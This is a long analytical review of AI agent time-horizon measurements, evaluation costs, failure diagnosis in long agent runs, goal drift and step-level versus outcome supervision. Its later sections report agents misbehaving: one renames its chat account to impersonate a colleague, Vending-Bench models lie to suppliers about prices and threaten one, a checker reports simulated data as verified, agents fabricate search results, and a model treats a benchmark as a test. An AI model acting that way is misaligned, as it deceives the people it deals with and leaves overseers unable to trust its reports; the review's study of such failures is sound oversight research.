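METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, so the bottom row of the table is calculated rather than measured. In a post for METR (2026) on the method's limits, one of the original study's main authors estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because a model can't score 99% on a set in which 2% of the tasks are broken.

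### The trend up to November 2026

METR's original measurements covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks changed the estimates for existing models, lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

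The enlarged set soon became too easy. Cotra, whose forecast relied on a different kind of horizon, now works with METR's evaluators. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

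METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

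Cotra also mentions much longer projects that agents had completed, though not perfectly, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. These projects would take a person weeks or months and had very precise specifications. The agents did better on them than their measured horizons would suggest.

### What it costs to time people

Suppose METR wanted fifty tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and asked two people to attempt each one. The attempts would take

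$$50 \times 2 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

or about 19 months of full-time work for one specialist. The next table gives the same calculation for other lengths, assuming pay of $100 an hour.

| Length of each task | Time for 100 attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 hours | $2,500 |
| 2 hours | 200 hours | $20,000 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 hours | $320,000 |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 16,700 hours | $1.67 million |

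Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, so if half the people fail, each usable measurement costs twice as much. METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating task lengths instead. *Time Horizon 1.1* had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These long tasks matter most for the newest models, but their lengths are the least certain.

Evaluation is much cheaper than training in one respect, because METR can reuse the times it records for people on its tasks with every later model, whereas a trainer pays for every attempt by every model. But a task is informative only while models sometimes fail it, so if horizons grow tenfold a year, the tasks have to get longer at the same pace. The cost of timing people on a new set of tasks would then also rise about tenfold a year.

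Running the models takes less time, but METR still needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation. The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and several people review the attempts that may have passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

METR keeps the cost of grading down by choosing tasks that a program can score. This affects what the horizon means, because developers can also train models on such tasks. METR writes that it is hard to make tasks of this kind without overestimating how well models do in the real world, since the evaluator would have to build more realistic training tasks than the laboratories do. On this account, automatic scoring lowers the cost of both training on a task and evaluating it, whatever its length. Longer tasks still take more human time, but that time grows in proportion to their length, not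 exponentially as a trainer's costs do when successes become rare.

Instead of running more tests, an evaluator can ask the developer. In its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview.

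### How reliable the figures are

A reader might worry that a few uncertain human times could undermine the whole trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

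- Including the uncertainty made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend is more robust because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor cancels out. If a horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times, or once every four months. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR believes, the horizon rises from 2.3 hours to 36.8, which is still four doublings. An error that grows with task length does change the trend. If METR is right about the short tasks but the long ones really take half as long as it believes, the horizon has risen only to 8 hours, and the doubling time is 5.3 months.

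ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind that can't be ruled out from the public data. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR's author raises the related concern that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most long tasks have no human completion times.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. He also replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve. The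 spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere.

A half-hour task was thus hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, and progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On the enlarged task set, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of that growth took place in the range where difficulty barely rose with task length. Some of the rapid progress of those years may therefore be a result of measuring tasks by how long they take humans. The growth since then is harder to explain this way, because it took place in a range where tasks that take humans longer are also more difficult for AI.

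METR's own checks show how much the horizon of a single model can depend on the analysis. These are the results for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for random errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The first of these changes has a large effect because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public tasks that involve optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The correction in the last row is needed because the tasks at the top of a list of noisy estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. METR stresses that it is very uncertain about the size of this effect. It thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of the statistics, often a factor of two in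 either direction.

Extrapolation is even less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the same results, and they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Tasks that need judgment

The figures so far come from tasks with clear answers. METR's November update also included tasks whose success no program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests.

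In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results don't show a fixed limit.

Designing a good evaluation can take a long time, and it may be months before anyone knows whether it measured the right thing. A poor result on that test could be due to the length of the work, the slow feedback, or both. Scoring an argument involves little more than reading it and thinking about it, so if models fall short at that too, the number of steps is unlikely to be the reason.

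A separate test of judgment supports this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final set of 92 pairs kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

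With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about five points either way, much less than the 17-point gap. A more serious problem is that the researchers' preferences determine the correct answers, so a model with better judgment would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The same problem arises with philosophical arguments, and with evaluation designs when their scorers also decide what counts as useful.

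These short tasks took a lot of work to evaluate. A program can check thousands of sums in a second, but Baig and colleagues needed experienced researchers, a round of discussion and a filter for confidence to get reliable answers to 92 two-option questions. The difficulty of checking answers also limits training. According to MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven progress in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Neither problem has much to do with how many actions the task takes.

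### What a month-long horizon would mean

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months, around late summer 2027. METR's original trend pointed to 2030. But METR's author calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" for several reasons.

Every task in METR's set is self-contained, and none involves a conversation with a person over several rounds, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual amount of feedback from a manager, or would need more or less. A manager's feedback also shortens the feedback delay, so two projects of the same length could differ greatly in how hard they are to learn or supervise if one includes more of it.

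No one has defined the full range of month-long tasks that evaluators should sample from, and different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends. Horizons already vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

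The shape of the trend is also uncertain. A system that could do anything a person can would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the assumption about how much faster can shift the predicted arrival of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Even a correct figure for month-long tasks wouldn't mean that people could hand such tasks over to AI. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if it is hard to check. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human effort, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably have more complicated problems each time, which will take longer to fix.

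### Horizons in real company work

AI companies can see how agents perform on work that wasn't designed as a test. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

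In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with measurements of how coding agents affect its research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). These results are compatible with the September announcement, which described what the system could do on well-defined tasks but did not promise that it would usually succeed.

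Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict the METR trend. At an 80% success rate, his ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's, which Google reported in the documentation for a Gemini 4 model. He compares these with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That estimate extrapolates METR's horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. When Naam instead compares the companies' figures with estimates for the models they measured, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

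His 26.7 hours is close to METR's 27, but it is a much stronger claim because METR's figure is for 50% success. If the curve for METR's best model is as shallow as Opus 4.6's was, its 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours. That is 13 times OpenAI's figure, so most of the factor of 133 comes from the extrapolation.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but a company's ordinary work includes requests that are mistaken or lack essential information. If 15% of real tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the same curve, its 94% horizon would be 16 minutes, close to the figure for OpenAI.

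The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours is harder to explain. A model with a 27-hour horizon and the same slope should complete about 79% of METR's three-hour tasks, or 67% if 15% of them were impossible. The agents did much worse on work of the same nominal length, so length alone can't account for the difference.

But the hours may not be equivalent. METR times people who are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, and they take longer than someone who knows the project. If outsiders need three times as long as OpenAI's researchers, a three-hour task at OpenAI corresponds to a nine-hour task at METR, and the predicted success rate is 66%. For this difference alone to lower the prediction to 46%, outsiders would have to take about 12 times as long. The model might also be weaker than the best model METR has tested, which would lower the prediction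 further.

Missing feedback explains much of what remains better than length does. METR's tasks have explicit success criteria, and an agent can often test its work against them. In real research the goal may be vague, and code can pass every test without being something a colleague would want to use. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it, even though the length of the work is the same and only the standard of success changes.

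Feedback can't be the whole explanation either. Engineers can test inference code comparatively easily by running it and measuring its speed, yet OpenAI's agents failed most of the complex tasks involving it. Knowledge of a large existing system may matter more for these tasks. OpenAI could separate these explanations by comparing tasks of equal length and recording how much background each task required and how soon anyone could tell whether the result was good.

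## Finding what went wrong in a long agent run

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose short task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent had not copied the repository when the run ended after 22 minutes.

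The job needed perhaps ten actions (its intrinsic horizon), but the run took 98 (its realised length). Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

All 98 actions add to the cost of the run, but a reviewer looking for damage needs to see only the two consequential ones, which software could find by listing every change to a shared system. Someone trying to fix the agent has to read more to learn why it renamed an account instead of searching the staff directory, but can skip most of the 81 turns of waiting. Oversight work therefore doesn't have to grow with a run's realised length, though it does if nobody can tell in advance which actions matter. A list of changes also won't show what the agent failed to do, such as copying the repository.

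### Where errors enter and what catches them

Wang, Wen and colleagues then studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. They had Claude, a language model, follow a written protocol to identify the earliest error in each run whose effects reached the final failure. They have not yet measured how closely people would agree with its annotations, but for 88 of the runs they could compare its choice with a step that human experts had marked as decisive. Claude's choice was within one step of the experts' in 59% of those runs.

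In those 88 runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and the end of the run was only 5.5 steps because many of the runs were short, but the longest gap was 126 steps. In 42% of all 95 runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had the information it needed. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

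Most of these errors were detectable before the run ended:

| What happened | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| The log contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem | 29 |
| Some response followed, usually a new plan or another try | 34 |
| The response fully removed the error | 0 |

In 19 runs an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on anyway. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When an agent did make a new plan, it usually kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the trouble came back in another form.

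These results suggest that late feedback is not the only reason long tasks are hard to oversee. In 32 of the runs, the contradicting evidence was already in the log when the agent made the error, so an overseer would only have had to read it and understand what it meant. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. They estimate that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35, because in most of the others it would have followed the same faulty plan again. They didn't rerun any agents to test these estimates.

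### A year of running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them well over a long run. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders goods from suppliers by email, sets prices and has a helper agent restock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. The model's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes.

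Each model had five runs, and one person played once for comparison.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model made far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The collapses usually began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. When that failed, it tried to fix a problem that would have resolved itself by the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal destruction unless he paid within one second. In an o3-mini run, the model spent about 1,300 messages typing out the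 names of its tools instead of calling them.

The growing amount of text in front of the model is an unlikely explanation for most of the collapses. If it were the cause, sales should stop at around the time the 30,000-token window fills up. On average, they stopped 51 days after that in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs and 86 days before it in Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. These averages of five runs per model can't rule out some effect of accumulated text, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one.

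Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is longer and harsher than its predecessor. A run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. A conference slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists the benchmark at 2,000 turns and the others at 175 or fewer. Even so, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average.

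Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much. Andon Labs says the top models stand out for finding goods at low prices, as well as for their steadiness. This suggests that the remaining gap has more to do with business skill than with task length.

A low score on the benchmark may also be unrelated to the length of the run. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation as a test and recalled details of the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came twelfth.

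The final balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for each soda and, thirteen steps later, told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00. To spot the lie, a reader has to compare two messages that look harmless on their own.

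Reading a whole run at a minute per message would take 50 to 100 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000, whereas a year-long run by GPT-6 Sol costs $104. Checking the agent's conduct can therefore cost far more than the run, although checking the balance costs almost nothing however long the run is.

Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context at the time or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the price up. Evidence from written reasoning may become scarcer for a reason unrelated to run length. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

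### Why errors don't simply compound

Under the $p^n$ formula, every step carries the same risk of ruining the run. If that were true, the first fatal errors in failed runs would follow a predictable pattern. Suppose a run would contain $\lambda$ fatal errors on average if it went on to its full length. Among the runs that fail, the share whose first error falls within the first fraction $x$ of the run is

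$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda x}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

When errors are rare, this is close to $x$, so about half of the first errors come in the first half of a run. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, half of them came in the first 18%, which would require $\lambda$ to be about 3.7. An agent with that error rate would complete only about 2% of its tasks. So either the agents almost always fail at such tasks, or the risk of an error is higher near the start.

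Another, less interesting explanation is that failing makes a run longer. The agent in the company chat went wrong within about the first 17 of its 98 actions, but this was early in the run only because the agent then waited for 81 turns. If it had given up after one turn, the same error would have come near the end of the run.

The errors did cluster by stage, however. In 58 of the 95 runs, they arose while an agent was planning or acting, and in 71 they first corrupted a plan or a set of supposed facts. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

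How an agent fails affects how much harder a longer task should be. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of 50-step tasks. One makes fatal errors at a constant rate, so it completes only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of 500-step tasks. The other fails only when it starts with a bad plan, so it still completes 80%. Most of the work of overseeing the second agent is reading its plan carefully, however long the task is.

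The vending machine runs also depart from the formula because their failures were not independent. One misunderstanding about delivery times caused many of them, and a model that learns to wait until the afternoon avoids all of those failures. Some agents recovered. In one Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the agent wrote that its business had failed, complained for hundreds of messages, then reread an old email, realised that the goods had arrived and resumed selling.

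### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can also go wrong without any single bad step. In goal drift, the agent gradually departs from the goal or instructions it received at the start. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded some form of drift in 36 of their 95 failed runs.

It seems natural that drift would keep growing with the length of a conversation, but *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in both artificial and realistic conversations, and that simply reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. A simple version of the paper's model explains why. Suppose that each turn adds an amount $e$ of drift and that the model corrects a fraction $r$ of the drift it already has:

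$$d_{t+1} = (1-r)\,d_t + e$$

Drift then settles at $e/r$, where each turn's correction cancels the new drift. With $e = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, it settles at 10. If reminders double $r$, it settles at 5. It grows without limit only if $r$ is zero, reaching 100 after 100 turns. If drift settles, an overseer could judge a long conversation fairly well from a moderately long one.

The content of an agent's history may matter more than its length. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents told to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This matters for anyone who gives the early part of a job to a cheap model and the rest to a better one.

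The summaries that let a model with a short context work through a long task can lose the goal altogether. Chen and colleagues warn that summarising can somewhat reduce correctness. Errors do compound here, because an instruction that one summary omits will be missing from every later one. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping an instruction, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is 36%. The obvious remedy is to store the original instructions separately and show them to the model at every step.

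An instruction can also get lost when one agent passes a job to another, even in a short run. In 10 of the 59 runs of the CaptainAgent system that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never received the real question. These runs had at most ten steps.

### Locating the decisive error

Whatever caused a failure, someone who wants to fix the agent has to find it in the log. This is the debugger's version of credit assignment, and researchers have measured how well it works at different lengths. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems into a benchmark called Who&When. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. With $Z = 1$ for a failed run and $Z = 0$ for a successful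 one, the decisive step of a run $\tau$ is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

where $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected and everything after it adjusted to match. Nobody reran the agents, so three experts had to judge from the logs what would have happened. It took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

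The benchmark has a short half and a long half. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives a maximum of ten turns for the short runs and an average of 52 for the long ones, which go up to 130. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. These are the average rates at which it named the exact step:

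| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Accuracy was much lower on the long runs, and in the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. But a long run also has more steps to choose from, so some of the decline would occur even if the model understood long and short logs equally well. Compared with guessing, the step-by-step method did better on the long runs than on the short ones.

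Repeated halving shows how much length alone should affect the search for an error. A 52-step run takes about six choices, so a success rate of 6.9% corresponds to getting each choice right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that made each choice with 95% reliability would find the error in 74% of 52-step runs. A 256-step run takes only two more choices, and the same judge would find the error in about 66% of them. The main problem in 2025 was that the judge was poor at telling whether a run had already gone wrong.

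Better judges have since raised the scores. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace the failure back along those links. This method identified the exact step in 52.7% of all Who&When runs. Accuracy still fell with length, from 45.8% for runs of 11 to 32 steps to 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130. The method reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of mostly very short runs with deliberately planted errors.

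The low scores on long runs may partly reflect flaws in the benchmark. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 26 of its 58 long runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The official labels still list one of the agents as the cause of the failure, so a method that correctly identified the blocked request as the cause would get no credit.

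*Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested several methods with a smaller model and found no clear relationship between log length and accuracy within the short half of Who&When. In the long half, the exact step was particularly hard to find in the longest logs, where irrelevant text surrounds the few signs of the error. Length may therefore matter little until a log has enough irrelevant text to make those signs hard to find.

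*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026), the largest test so far, contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. With the same model throughout, five existing methods found the exact step of the decisive error in 2.8% to 13.2% of the runs, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. A new method, which retrieves suspicious steps and then checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction, reached 24.1%.

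Within the benchmark, all six methods were most accurate on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as runs got longer. The new method scored 18.6% on the second-longest group and 23.6% on the longest. Accuracy also didn't consistently fall when the error was further from the end of the run. Zhang, Feng and colleagues caution that the groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length.

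The kind of record may matter more than its length. The software repair runs were unusually long, averaging 287 steps, yet the new method did better on them than on any other kind of task, at 38.3%. Those runs come from a system in which agents pass written instructions to one another, and the method uses those instructions when the log includes them. In a smaller test, removing the instructions lowered overall accuracy from 28% to 24.5%, which could be chance.

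People find these long logs hard too. When two annotators independently examined the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. They had to judge which of several mistakes mattered and whether the agents would have recovered from it. Delayed feedback wasn't the problem, since they could see the whole run and its result. Longer runs make that judgment harder when they contain more mistakes and attempted repairs, so debugging probably gets harder with length, though no experiment has yet varied length alone.

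A good diagnosis can also help improve an agent. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses of failed spreadsheet tasks to revise the agent's written instructions. On new tasks, the revised instructions raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points more than an existing method that also learned from failures.

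## Grading every step or only the final answer

If someone can find the wrong step in a failed attempt, a trainer can penalise that step and leave the others alone. Process supervision extends this to every attempt, so someone has to judge each step instead of only the final result. In principle, this makes long tasks easier to train on and to oversee, because the model learns sooner which actions to repeat and learns to work in steps that people have approved. Two teams tested whether the extra grading is worthwhile on mathematics problems and reached different conclusions.

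### Two studies of mathematics problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Some versions were trained on final answers alone and others on complete human-written solutions. They also trained two reward models, which score solutions. The outcome reward model learned from whether each final answer was right. The process reward model learned from people, who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

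The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The last column below gives the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

| The model learned from | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
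| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps barely changed the number of right answers but greatly changed the reasoning behind them. The figures for reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% error rate is an average. It would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The solutions were short arithmetic, so their length can't explain why people found the steps hard to judge.

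The outcome reward model was fairly good at judging steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the agreement with step labels may not hold in domains outside mathematics where bad steps can help produce a good result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

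Six months later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the same comparison on MATH, a harder set of problems, using about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems in a representative subset of the test set. It did better than the outcome reward model throughout, and its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from, according to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023).

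The studies disagree about whether step labels produce more right answers. Lightman's team used harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels, and either difference may explain the disagreement. Uesato's team had so few step labels that they started their process reward model from a copy of their outcome reward model, which would have made the two more alike. Neither study compared short problems with long ones, so they don't show whether step labels become more valuable as tasks get longer.

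OpenAI called the result a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers lose by choosing a safer method, but here the safer method performed better. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

Later work supports the finding about reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trained four open models with GRPO on final answers alone. The models' predictions became more accurate, but their written reasoning became substantially worse and less consistent. This kind of training removes the need to grade each step, but it leaves an overseer with a less reliable account of the model's reasoning.

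### How a process reward model scores a solution

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a right answer with faulty reasoning. A man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. Of the three solutions below, the second is closely based on what their model wrote, and the other two are made up.

- **A:** He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In two days he uses 6 × 2 = 12.
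- **B:** He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12.
- **C:** He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In two days he uses 6 × 2 = 14.

A process reward model estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is free of errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies these probabilities to get a score for the whole solution. With made-up probabilities, the scores look like this:

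| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product | Score from the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A trainer who grades only the final answer rewards B's nonsense as much as A's sound reasoning, and penalises C's correct first step along with its mistake.

The product of the step probabilities becomes harder to interpret as solutions get longer. If each of a hundred steps has a 0.98 probability of being correct, the solution scores 0.13. That score is right if the probabilities are accurate, because a solution that long probably contains an error somewhere. But if the reward model never gives any step more than 0.98, even when the step is clearly correct, a long, sound solution will score lower than a doubtful one with only a few steps.

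A developer can use the scores to choose among finished solutions, as in the table of results above, or to train the model. For training, Uesato's team had the model generate 96 versions of each step, kept the one their process reward model scored highest and continued from there. Each step was its own episode, so the horizon was one step however long the solution was. Despite this extreme horizon reduction, 12.9% of final answers were wrong, compared with 12.7% after training with the outcome reward model. The solutions were only about six steps long, which may be too short for better credit assignment to matter much.

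### Replacing the human labels

By 2026, researchers had found several ways to label steps without asking people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the best-known one, Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by having a model complete the solution from that point several times. If 12 of 20 completions reach the right answer, the step scores 60%. A later method, OmegaPRM, uses tree search to produce these labels at larger scale.

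The cost of this method rises steeply with length. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps and the model writes $k$ continuations after each one. The continuation after step $t$ has $n-t$ steps left to write, so the total is

$$k\sum_{t=1}^{n}(n-t) = \frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

With 20 continuations per step, labelling a six-step solution takes 300 extra steps and labelling a 100-step solution takes 99,000. The labels also become less accurate on long tasks, where trainers most need the method. If each step of a 500-step task is 99% reliable, all 20 continuations after a correct first step will fail in about 87% of cases, and the step will score zero.

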